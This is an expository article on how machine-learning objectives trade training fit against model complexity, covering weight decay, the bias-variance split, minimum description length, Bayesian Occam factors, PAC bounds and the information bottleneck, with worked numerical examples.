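# The trade-off between task performance and generalisation in machine learning

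## Fitting a task, generalising, and the two-term objective

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a model to examples in the hope that it will also do well on new cases. A spam filter, for example, learns from a few thousand labelled emails but has to classify mail that hasn't arrived yet. A model flexible enough to capture the real pattern in its examples can usually capture coincidences in them too. If the sample happens to contain six spam messages sent on a Tuesday and no legitimate ones sent that day, a flexible filter may learn to treat Tuesday as a sign of spam. Statisticians and neural-network researchers arrived at much the same remedy: they have the learner minimise both its error on the examples and some measure of its own complexity. Researchers still disagree about whether and when this remedy is right.

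A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between the predicted value and the true one. A model's *training loss* is its average loss on the training examples, and its *test loss* is its average loss on new examples from the same source. The *generalisation gap* is the test loss minus the training loss, so a model can have a high test loss because its training loss is high, because the gap is large, or both.

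A learner can compute and reduce its training loss, but it cannot compute the test loss because it has only a sample from the source. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples and measure the loss on those. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) warn in *Mathematics of Data Science* that this gives only an estimate, and that noise in the held-back set, repeated use of the set, or a change in the source can distort it.

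A model *overfits* when it fits the noise in its training examples, and *underfits* when it misses real structure in the data. In the textbook picture, training error keeps falling as the model grows more complex, while test error falls at first and then rises. Rohlfs (2022) reproduced this pattern with simulated data in *Generalization in neural networks*, and also compared how popular image classifiers performed on their original data and on a separately compiled test set. Training performance had improved steadily over the years, but overfitting still accounted for errors on 20% or more of the test cases.

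### The two-term objective

The remedy in its general form is to minimise

training loss + λ × complexity,

where the *penalty coefficient* λ sets how much complexity counts against fit. At λ = 0 the learner cares only about fit. As λ grows, it moves towards whatever the complexity measure treats as simplest, almost regardless of the data.

An early version for neural networks is *weight decay*, which measures complexity by the size of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). Krogh and Hertz analysed it in the early 1990s in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They added ½λΣwᵢ² to the error, where the wᵢ are the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the objective, and the extra term subtracts a small fraction of every weight at each step. Without the error term, the weights would decay exponentially to zero.

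They proved what this does in a linear network. When there are too few examples to determine the weights, many solutions have zero training error, and even a tiny λ selects the one with the smallest weights, which is the best choice on average. When the training targets contain random errors, a well-chosen λ also stops the network from fitting some of that noise. For non-linear networks, the proof holds only close to the ideal weights. Beyond that, they offered a philosophical argument that the smallest solution is, loosely, the one "that Ockham would probably have chosen."

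In one experiment, a network with about 8,400 weights learned to pronounce English from training sets of 400 to 5,000 words and was tested on 1,000 other words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on the new words. It also reduced the share of wrongly chosen sounds, but by less.

Statisticians call the linear case ridge regression. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write nearly every kind of learning problem in the same two-term form, and say that the first term would be enough with unlimited data and computing power. On that reading, the penalty compensates for limited data and computing power.

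### A worked example

Suppose the task is to estimate the mean μ of some quantity. The true value is μ = 1, the individual observations scatter around it with variance 4, and the learner has n of them, with sample mean x̄. It chooses the estimate m that minimises

(x̄ − m)² + λm².

The first term, (x̄ − m)², differs from the training loss only by a constant. The training loss is the average squared distance from the observations to m, which equals (x̄ − m)² plus the variance of the observations, and the variance does not depend on m. The second term penalises distance from zero, which is taken as the simplest answer. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives m = x̄/(1 + λ), so the penalty shrinks the sample mean towards zero.

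The estimate can now be wrong in two ways. On average x̄ equals μ, so on average m equals μ/(1 + λ), which falls short of the truth by λμ/(1 + λ). That systematic shortfall is the *bias*. The sample mean also varies from one sample to the next, with variance 4/n, and shrinking it cuts that to (4/n)/(1 + λ)². This is the *variance* of the estimate. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance:

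expected error = (λ²μ² + 4/n) / (1 + λ)².

This is the one-parameter case of Bandeira and colleagues' formula for ridge regression. The table shows its values for a small and a large sample, along with the expected training and test losses.

| n | λ | Bias² | Variance | Expected error | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
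| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.99 | 4.01 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 | 4.2425 | 4.2525 | 0.01 |

With four observations, λ = 1 halves the error relative to no penalty, which is the best any λ can do. At λ = 3 the error rises again to 0.625. With 400 observations, λ = 1 makes the error about 25 times larger than no penalty would, because there is very little variance to remove and the penalty adds as much bias as before.

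So the best λ depends on the amount of data. Minimising the formula gives λ = 4/(nμ²), which is 1 for the small sample and 0.01 for the large one. For the large sample, even the best λ only lowers the error from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Krogh and Hertz found the same rule for their linear network, where the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the mean squared size of the true weights. Their error term is a sum over examples, not an average, so a fixed λ has less effect as the number of examples grows.

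The last column shows that λ = 1 halves the generalisation gap in both samples. With 400 observations, however, it also raises the test loss by almost 0.25, because it narrows the gap by only 0.01 while raising the training loss by about 0.25. Evidence that a penalty shrinks the gap is therefore not enough to show that it helps, since a small gap has no value by itself.

The formula for the best λ can't be used directly because it contains μ, the quantity being estimated. If the true mean were 10 instead of 1, then λ = 1 with four observations would give an error of 25.25, against 1 with no penalty. The penalty amounts to a guess that the true mean is near zero, and it reduces the error when that guess is good. In practice, people choose λ by cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they split the data into five or ten parts, fit the model on all but one, and measure its error on the part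 left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then keep the λ with the lowest average error.

Charles Stein proved that for three or more quantities estimated together, there is a shrinkage estimator with a lower total expected error than ordinary least squares, whatever the true values are. The amount of shrinkage has to depend on the data for this to work.

The split into bias and variance holds well beyond this example. Suppose each observed value y is a true function f(x) plus noise of variance σ², and a learner fits a predictor to a random training set. Then, at any given x,

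expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ².

The proof writes the error as a sum of three terms: the noise, the difference between the truth and the learner's average prediction over all possible training sets, and the difference between that average and the learner's actual prediction. Squaring the sum produces cross terms that average to zero. No learner can remove the noise variance σ², which contributes 4 to every test loss in the table, but a penalty can reduce variance in the predictions in exchange for more bias.

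### Three things "generalisation" can mean

In the example, new observations came from the same source as the old ones. People also use the word "generalisation" for harder things. Rohlfs distinguishes six kinds, running from new samples up to semantic understanding. For the dispute over complexity penalties, three meanings matter:

- **New examples from the same source.** This is what test loss measures.
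- **Examples from a different source**, or *out-of-distribution generalisation*: a filter built on office email, say, meeting the email of teenagers.
- **Ease of learning a further task**, or *plasticity*: how well a trained model takes to new material when its training continues.

A penalty can help with one of these and harm another. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A stronger weight penalty on the final layer raised accuracy on new ImageNet pictures from 77.0% to 77.7%. They then froze the networks and trained a simple linear classifier on the networks' internal activity to tell car models apart. On this task, the stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 50.3%. When they instead trained the whole network on the cars, accuracy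 was almost the same without the extra penalty (91.3%) as with it (91.5%), so the penalty's effect also depends on how one adapts the model to the new task.

In language models, however, choosing the weight decay λ by the loss on held-out text can give a worse starting point for further training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with different amounts of weight decay and then trained each one further on reasoning tasks. For a model with a billion weights and a long first phase of training, the usual setting of 0.1 gave a lower loss on held-out text than 0.3 or 1.0, but the model that had started with 0.3 did best after the further training.

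Out-of-distribution behaviour is harder to steer, because the training data may not determine what the right behaviour is. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training example. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other accepts it only if the brackets nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings where the two rules disagree, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few judged by the first bracket alone. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers but the nesting rule more common in networks with two, so it is hard to say which rule is simpler under this penalty.

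*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reaches a related conclusion theoretically. If a model can rely on a shortcut that works only in the training source, a suitable penalty can improve its out-of-distribution results without changing its results on that source, so the improvement would not appear in same-source test loss.

### Measuring in bits

Squared weights are one measure of complexity. Two of the main theories use information instead, which requires three quantities that a weather report can illustrate. Suppose that in some town a day is sunny with probability 1/2, cloudy with probability 1/4, rainy with probability 1/8, and snowy with probability 1/8.

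*Entropy* measures the average number of bits the best possible code needs to report an outcome. A good code gives common outcomes shorter strings of bits. If the probabilities of sun, cloud, rain and snow are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, we can code them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average message is then 1.75 bits long, which equals the entropy. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) shows that, in general, the best code that a receiver can decode as it arrives has an average length within one bit of the entropy.

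*KL divergence* is the average number of extra bits a message needs when its code is made for the wrong probabilities. A newcomer who thinks all four kinds of weather are equally likely would use 2 bits for every report. A code made for the true probabilities would average 1.75 bits, so the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the newcomer's is 0.25 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces your uncertainty about another. Suppose people in the town wear sunglasses only on sunny days, and you learn only whether they are wearing them. On half the days you know the weather exactly, and on the rest 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain. Your average uncertainty drops from 1.75 bits to 0.75, so the mutual information between sunglasses and weather is 1 bit.

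Deep networks are usually trained to minimise *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This is also the length of the message in a code built from the model's predictions. The newcomer's log-loss is 2 bits a day, of which 1.75 is entropy and 0.25 is KL divergence. No forecaster can change the entropy, so Jeon and Van Roy can treat lowering the expected log-loss and lowering the KL divergence as the same task. Log-loss measures fit in bits, so if complexity is also measured in bits, the two terms share a unit and λ no longer has to be an arbitrary conversion factor between them.

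### Where the views part

The description-length view starts from that possibility and holds that we should prefer the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data together. The information-bottleneck view applies the penalty to what a network represents, so a learner should keep only the information about its input that helps to predict the target.

Others doubt that the penalty is needed. Very large networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict well, and sometimes their test loss falls again as they grow past the size at which, according to textbooks, they should overfit. Supporters of this view conclude that size and the training procedure can make a network generalise without an explicit complexity term. A more radical objection is that simplicity should not be rewarded, since the simplest rule that fits may be a shortcut. Maier and colleagues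 give the example of a vision model that recognises insects partly by the foliage behind them.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions, but much of it can be tested by experiment. If compression explains why networks generalise, then networks should compress their representations as they train, and some measure of complexity should predict the generalisation gap. If size and training procedure are enough to explain it, it is less clear what an explicit penalty adds in training a language model, or whether the answer changes when training text is scarce. Another question is whether fitting one task more closely makes a model worse at others. For people building these systems, the most important test is whether adding compression to the objective produces a better learner.

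## The view that the shortest total description generalises best

When fit and complexity are measured in the same unit, a learner can add them and keep the model with the smallest total. This is the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), which Rissanen (1978) introduced for time series in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. The number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the assumed model, so minimising that number gives both the model's size and its parameter values.

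The usual argument for linking short descriptions to good predictions is that both depend on regularity in the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third looks random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, which is enough to shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits. The regularities that make the first and third strings compressible would also help you guess their next bits.

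The regularity could still be a fluke, but this is unlikely if the description is much shorter than the data. There are few short strings of bits, so at most one data string in 2ᵏ can have a description more than k bits shorter than itself. If fair coin tosses produced the data, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This holds only if one chooses the code before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can invent a code in which that string is written "1".

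### Why a probability model is a code

In the weather example, more likely outcomes had shorter messages. In general, an outcome with probability p gets a message of log₂(1/p) bits. For the receiver to know where each message ends, no message may be the beginning of another. Such codes obey the *Kraft inequality*: if L(x) is the length of the message for x, the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all outcomes is at most 1. The numbers 2^(−L(x)) therefore behave like probabilities, so every such code defines a probability model. Conversely, every probability model has a code with lengths log₂(1/P(x)), rounded up to whole bits. The rounding adds less than one bit in total if the sender encodes the whole data set as a single message.

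In a *two-part code*, the sender first describes a model and then describes the data with its help:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model).

The second part is −log₂ P(data | model), which is the training log-loss summed over the examples. Dividing everything by the number of examples n gives

training loss + L(model)/n,

which is the two-term objective with complexity in bits and λ = 1/n. Nobody has to tune λ, and it shrinks as data accumulate, as the best λ did in ridge regression.

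L(model) is the hard part because a model can have a long description in one code and a short one in another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that, for neural networks, the choice of a prior over the weights determines what counts as short. Critics of simplicity emphasise this freedom. Rissanen responded by looking for codes that do nearly as well as possible in the worst case, which can be illustrated with a coin.

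### The coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 80 heads. A code built for a fair coin uses one bit per toss, so it uses 100 bits. A code built for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time uses 0.32 bits for each head and 2.32 for each tail, for a total of 72.2 bits.

The receiver also has to know the figure of 80%. Naming one of the 101 possible counts of heads, from 0 to 100, takes 6.7 bits. But with 100 tosses, the observed share of heads typically misses the coin's true bias by about 0.04, so stating it to the nearest 0.01 gives more precision than the data can support. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so only about √n different values are worth telling apart, and naming one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. Rissanen assigned this length to each parameter in 1978, leaving out constants that do not grow with n. For 100 tosses this is 3.3 bits, so the full description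 takes 72.2 + 3.3 = 75.5 bits with the fitted coin, against 100 with the fair one.

With 10 tosses and 6 heads, the fitted coin needs 11.4 bits in total, 9.7 for the tosses and 1.7 to describe the coin, while the fair coin needs 10. The fitted coin always matches the tosses at least as well as the fair coin, but here that saves only 0.3 bits, less than the 1.7 it takes to describe. If 60% of tosses continue to come up heads, the fair coin still gives a slightly shorter total after 100 tosses (100 bits against 100.4), but after 1,000 tosses the fitted coin's total is clearly shorter (976 bits against 1,000).

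MDL's supporters defend it as a strategy for small samples that makes no claim that simple models are more likely to be true. This is their reply to critics such as Geoff Webb, whom Grünwald quotes as asking: "What good are simple models of a complex world?" If the true curve is exponential and the learner can choose only among polynomials, no polynomial is correct, but MDL selects higher and higher degrees as the sample grows, and the selected curve converges to the exponential.

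Counting parameters is only a rough way to measure complexity. Psychologists have two formulas for how the brightness of a light depends on its intensity, Fechner's and Stevens's, and each has two free parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt, whose experiment Grünwald describes, generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of the samples, although it was the wrong one, because it is more flexible and can match more patterns of noise.

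Later versions of MDL measure this flexibility directly. Each data set that could have occurred is given a probability by the member of the family that fits it best. The family's score is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. A family with only one member scores log₂ 1 = 0, because its probabilities add up to one. The more data sets a family can fit well, the higher its score. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the formula for coins. For 10 tosses the sum is 4.66, so the score is 2.2 bits, compared with 1.7 bits from the rough formula. This makes the fitted coin's total 11.9 bits.

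### Sending the labels without sending the model

Using ½ log₂ n bits per parameter gives absurdly long descriptions for a neural network. With a million weights and 50,000 training images, the weights take 7.8 million bits. If each image belongs to one of ten classes, sending all the labels without a model takes only about 166,000 bits. The formula assumes far more examples than parameters, so it doesn't apply here. A different kind of code, the *prequential code* (short for "predictive sequential"), avoids describing the weights.

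Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain the total description as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the images, identical copies of an untrained network, and the same training procedure with the same settings, but only Alice has the labels.

1. Both run the network on the first image, which gives a probability for each possible label.
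2. Alice sends the true label in the code built from those probabilities. If the network gave it probability p, this takes log₂(1/p) bits.
3. Bob decodes the label. Both now train their networks on this example in exactly the same way, so the copies remain identical.
4. They go on to the next image and repeat the process until Bob has every label.

Bob ends up with both the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sends any weights. In practice, researchers reduce computing time by sending the labels in blocks and training only after each block.

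In the coin example, a rule attributed to Laplace can take the place of the network. It predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If the tosses are head, head, tail, head, the rule gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. The messages take 1, 0.58, 2 and 0.74 bits, or 4.3 altogether. For 100 tosses with 80 heads, in any order, the total is 75.5 bits, almost exactly the same as with the two-part code.

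The *regret* of a prequential code is its length minus the length of the same data under the final model. Encoding all 100 tosses takes 72.2 bits with the best-fitting coin and 3.3 bits more with Laplace's rule, so the rule's regret is 3.3 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for networks, where the final model is the one trained on the full data set. Regret corresponds to L(model) in the two-part code, because it counts the extra bits Alice sends when Bob doesn't have the trained model from the start.

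Regret is large when a network memorises random labels. The network can only guess each label before training on it, so Alice must send the full 3.3 bits for each of 50,000 ten-class labels. After training, the network reproduces every label, so the length under the final model is close to zero and nearly all of the 166,000 bits are regret. Donoway and colleagues' own measure, *excess description length*, instead subtracts the final model's loss on new examples. It is near zero for random labels, because the network has learned nothing it could use on new examples.

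The prequential code also gives the most direct reason to connect compression with generalisation. Alice encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so the length of each message is the loss on a new example. Memorising labels therefore doesn't shorten the total, and the code needs no separate penalty for it. But the total includes the losses from early in training. If two learners reach the same test loss, the one that gets there sooner has the shorter code. The length also depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples, not only on the finished network.

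### Bayesian inference and the Occam factor

A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a distribution over parameter values chosen before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior* afterwards. To compare two families of models, a Bayesian computes each family's *marginal likelihood*: the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the marginal likelihood of one particular sequence of n tosses with h heads is

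P(data) = 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, h)),

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to arrange h heads among n tosses. For 80 heads in 100, −log₂ P(data) is 75.5 bits. This is exactly the length of the prequential code, because Laplace's rule is what a Bayesian with this prior would predict at each toss.

One can split the marginal likelihood into two factors:

P(data) = P(data | best-fitting parameter) × Occam factor.

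The *Occam factor* is roughly the share of the prior that remains plausible after seeing the data. After 100 tosses, the posterior peaks near 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A rectangle of the same height and area would be about 2.5 standard deviations wide, or 0.1. The prior was uniform over a range of 1, so the Occam factor is about 0.1. Taking negative base-2 logarithms turns the product of the best-fit likelihood and the Occam factor into a sum of 72.2 bits of misfit and log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits of complexity. A family with many adjustable parameters spreads its prior over many possibilities, and its complexity term grows as the data rule more of them out.

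The fair coin has nothing to adjust, so its Occam factor is 1. For 6 heads in 10 flips, its marginal likelihood is about 2.3 times that of the adjustable coin. For 80 heads in 100 flips, the adjustable coin's marginal likelihood is about 23 million times that of the fair coin.

So a Bayesian who compares marginal likelihoods already trades fit against complexity, without adding a penalty. The two schools still disagree about what the prior means. Grünwald treats it as a way to get short codes, so it is reasonable to put a prior on models that everyone knows to be false, such as the simple word-counting models in many spam filters. A strict Bayesian can't easily justify this, because they take a prior to express belief. Grünwald and Roos accordingly treat the marginal likelihood as one good code among several.

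### From weight decay to free energy

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied these ideas to neural networks. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs for the training cases. Their simplest scheme assumes that both the weights and the network's errors follow bell curves centred on zero. Under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the code length of a number x is x²/(2σ²) nats plus a constant (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The total to minimise is therefore

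Σ(errors)²/(2σ_error²) + Σ(weights)²/(2σ_weight²),

which is ordinary weight decay. Only the ratio σ_error²/σ_weight² affects which weights are best, and this ratio is λ. Krogh and Hertz had reached the same value for linear networks by minimising the expected test error. The code does not remove the need for tuning, though. Someone has to supply the two variances, and Hinton and van Camp say that it is usually better to choose the ratio on held-out data than to guess it.

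They also thought the scheme wasted bits, because it sends every weight with the same fine precision, and many weights could change quite a lot without much effect on the network's predictions. So they replaced each weight with a bell curve Q, whose mean and width both change during training. A wider Q takes fewer bits to send but adds more noise to the predictions. The number of bits needed for a weight becomes KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence from Q to a prior P that the sender and receiver have agreed on. If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 takes about 6.1 bits when its standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.6 bits when it is 0.5.

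The *bits-back* argument explains why a random number takes fewer bits to send than a precise one. The sender uses some random bits, which could be part of another message, to pick a precise value from Q. The sender then transmits that value in full, along with the network's errors. The receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs, run the same learning algorithm, and arrive at the same Q. Knowing Q and the value picked from it, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver has recovered those bits too, they are subtracted from the number used to send the value, which leaves KL(Q‖P) on average.

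The whole quantity to minimise is

F = (misfit averaged over Q) + KL(Q‖P),

where the misfit is −log P(data | weights). This is the *variational free energy*. The name comes from statistical physics, where free energy is expected energy minus entropy (at a temperature of 1), and F takes that form if the energy of a setting of the weights is −log of its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. In his work on the free-energy principle in neuroscience, Karl Friston describes the same two terms as accuracy and complexity.

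A little algebra connects F to the marginal likelihood:

F = −log P(data) + KL(Q‖posterior).

KL divergence is never negative, so F is never below the Bayesian code length, and the two are equal when Q is the exact posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, but one can search a manageable family of distributions for the Q with the lowest F. Bayesians treat this Q as an approximation to the posterior, and Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, show that one can equally well read its F as a code length.

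Suppose the coin's bias must be 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, with equal prior probability, and it lands heads 80 times in 100. If Q puts all its weight on 0.8, the misfit is 72.19 bits and the KL term is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, for a total of 75.36, the same as the two-part code. The exact posterior retains some uncertainty, with about 92% on 0.8, 7% on 0.7 and 1% on 0.9. This raises the average misfit by 0.33 bits but lowers the KL term by 0.45, so the total drops to 75.24.

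### Why brevity gives a guarantee

So far the argument has been that compression and prediction draw on the same regularities. There is also a theorem. Suppose a model has a description of K bits in a code that someone fixed before seeing the data, and that the n training examples are independent draws from one source. Let "error" mean the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

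test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.08 for a model of 1,000 bits and 0.26 for one of 10,000 bits. So a 1,000-bit model that gets 10% of its training examples wrong has a better guarantee (at most 18% test error) than a 10,000-bit model that gets none wrong (at most 26%).

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the full proof, which is short. If a model is chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the probability of its test error exceeding its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of training examples. But a learner picks its model because it does well on the training data, so the inequality doesn't apply to that model. The proof therefore needs a guarantee that holds for every model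 at once.

The proof gives each model an allowance, which is the largest probability with which the guarantee may fail for that model. Models with longer descriptions get smaller allowances, and a model of K bits gets δ × 2^(−K). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this allowance and solving for t gives the square root in the theorem. The chance that the guarantee fails for at least one model is at most the sum of the allowances, which is at most δ by the Kraft inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds for all the models, including whichever one the learner picks.

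The theorem holds even if the world is complex and the code is badly chosen. A bad code gives the useful models long descriptions, so their guarantees are weak but still valid. The learner also does not have to aim for short descriptions. One can train a network in any way, compress it, and use the file size for K, plus a small overhead to mark where the file ends.

A long description weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that a model will do badly. With 50,000 examples, the added term reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, beyond which the theorem rules nothing out. A network with a million 32-bit weights is over 200 times that size.

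Complexity also counts differently in the theorem and in MDL. In the two-part code it adds K/n per example, which halves when the data double. The added term in the theorem depends on the square root of K/n, so halving it takes about four times the data. A model that minimises total description length therefore need not have the best guarantee. Grünwald and John Langford even constructed classification problems in which none of the candidate models described the source correctly and MDL kept overfitting however large the sample became. Modified versions of MDL avoid this failure, but they minimise a quantity that can no longer be interpreted as the length of a code.

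*PAC-Bayes* theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the guarantee from single models to distributions over models. The learner chooses a distribution Q after seeing the data, and the theorem bounds the average test error of models drawn from Q. Apart from small corrections, the bound replaces K ln 2 with KL(Q‖P) in nats, where P is a prior fixed in advance. If Q puts all its probability on one model, KL(Q‖P) is log(1/P(model)), and the result is very close to the bound above. If many neighbouring settings of the weights work about equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which lowers the KL term for the same reason that less precise weights took fewer bits to send. A network whose weights fill a 32-million-bit file may therefore have a KL term far smaller than 32 million bits, but how much smaller has to be measured for each network.

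## The view that a learner should keep only what predicts the target

The *information bottleneck* measures how many bits a model's representation keeps about each input, whereas description length measures how many bits it takes to write down the model. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method*, using speech as an example. A recording holds far more bits than a transcript because it also captures the speaker's voice and the noise in the room. If you only want to know which words someone spoke, you can discard the details of the voice and the noise.

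In general there is an input X, a target Y that determines what counts as relevant, and a representation T computed from X alone. An *encoder* p(t|x) gives the probability of each codeword t for each input x. The best encoder minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the input, and the second is β times the number of bits it keeps about the target. At β = 0, the best code gives every input the same codeword. As β grows, the code becomes more detailed.

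This is another two-term objective. The lowest expected log-loss anyone can reach when predicting Y from T is the uncertainty about Y that remains once T is known, which is H(Y) − I(T;Y), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y. Dividing the objective by β and adding the constant H(Y) gives

lowest expected log-loss from T + (1/β) × I(X;T),

so 1/β plays the part of λ. The fit term here is an expected loss under the true probabilities, not a training loss. Tishby and colleagues assumed that the learner already knows the joint distribution of X and Y, and they set aside the problem of estimating it from a sample.

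### Four kinds of sky

Suppose the morning sky is equally likely to be dark, grey, hazy or clear, and that rain follows with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. X is the state of the sky and Y is whether it rains. Specifying X takes 2 bits, and knowing it removes 0.325 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y.

A coarser code could use one codeword for dark and grey skies and another for hazy and clear ones. It takes 1 bit, and the probability of rain is 0.8 given the first codeword and 0.2 given the second. The codeword still gives 0.278 bits of information about rain, so merging the skies in pairs discards 1 bit about the input but only about 0.05 bits about the target.

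| Code | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 2 | β = 10 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One codeword for everything | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Dark with grey, hazy with clear | 1 | 0.278 | 0.44 | **−1.78** | −7.34 |
| Dark with hazy, grey with clear | 1 | 0.029 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| All four separate | 2 | 0.325 | 1.35 | −1.25 | **−7.75** |

The first pairing beats a single codeword when β is above about 3.6, where 0.278β exceeds 1, and beats the full code when β is below about 21, where 0.047β is less than 1. Between those values it is the best of all possible groupings. The other pairing in the table saves as many bits, but it groups skies that call for different forecasts and loses nearly all the information about rain.

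### Compression without a chosen measure of damage

Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* deals with codes that discard information. It requires a distortion function d(x,t), which scores how bad it is to represent x by t, and gives the smallest mutual information I(X;T) that keeps the average distortion below a set limit. Choosing d is difficult. For speech, nobody can list exactly which features of the sound a listener relies on, and an arbitrary d amounts to an arbitrary choice of features.

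In the bottleneck, Y makes this choice. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best code has the same form as a rate-distortion code whose distortion is

d(x,t) = KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)),

the extra log-loss from forecasting Y with the codeword when one could have used the input itself. For the paired skies this is 0.053 bits when the sky is dark or clear and 0.041 bits when it is grey or hazy. The average is 0.047 bits, exactly the information about rain that merging loses. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the original case for using mutual information was largely intuitive, and the link to a well-posed coding problem, with log-loss as the distortion, came later.

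The bottleneck also extends an older idea from statistics. T is *sufficient* for Y if it keeps all the information that X has about Y, and it is *minimal* if no other sufficient T keeps less about X. If grey skies brought rain exactly as often as dark ones, a minimal sufficient T would merge them without losing any information about rain. Because the four skies have different chances of rain, T has to keep them all apart, and in most real problems hardly any two inputs lead to exactly the same forecast. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) describes the bottleneck as relaxing the requirement of sufficiency, so that T may lose some information about Y, with β setting the penalty for the loss.

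A sufficient representation is still useful as a first step. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) proves that one can compute such a representation once, without choosing β, and then compress it in a second stage, which is the only one that depends on β. Here the first stage would replace each sky with its chance of rain, and the second could then produce the best code for any β from those chances alone.

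### Finding the best code

The best encoder satisfies three equations at once:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t))) / Z(x,β)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

In the first equation, Z(x,β) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. Under this equation, an input is assigned mostly to codewords that are frequently used and that give nearly the same forecast as the input. The second equation gives the frequency of each codeword, and the third gives its forecast, averaged over the inputs assigned to it.

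Each equation depends on the others, so the algorithm starts from a guess and applies them in turn until the values stop changing. It generalises the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method in rate-distortion theory, which updates only the first two quantities and keeps the codewords' meanings fixed.

Take β = 5 and two codewords, each used half the time, with initial forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 for rain. A dark sky has a 0.9 chance of rain, and its KL divergence is 0.23 nats to the first codeword and 0.55 to the second. The first equation therefore sends it to the first codeword with probability

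e^(−5 × 0.23) / (e^(−5 × 0.23) + e^(−5 × 0.55)) ≈ 0.83.

For grey, hazy and clear skies, the same calculation gives 0.69, 0.31 and 0.17. The two codewords remain equally common. The first codeword's forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.67 when it is averaged over the skies now assigned to that codeword. Later rounds raise it to 0.74, 0.77 and 0.78, and it settles just above 0.78. By then, 99% of dark skies and 93% of grey skies go to the first codeword.

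This code is *soft*, because the same sky can receive either codeword. It keeps only 0.79 bits about the sky and 0.246 about rain, for an objective of −0.44, compared with −0.39 for the strict pairing at the same β. Soft codes also become worthwhile at lower values of β. The two codewords separate at β = 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a strict pairing, and the next split comes at about 16 instead of 21. Below 2.5, each round pulls the forecasts closer together until the codewords are identical. Tishby and colleagues compare these thresholds, where the form of the best code changes, to phase transitions in physics.

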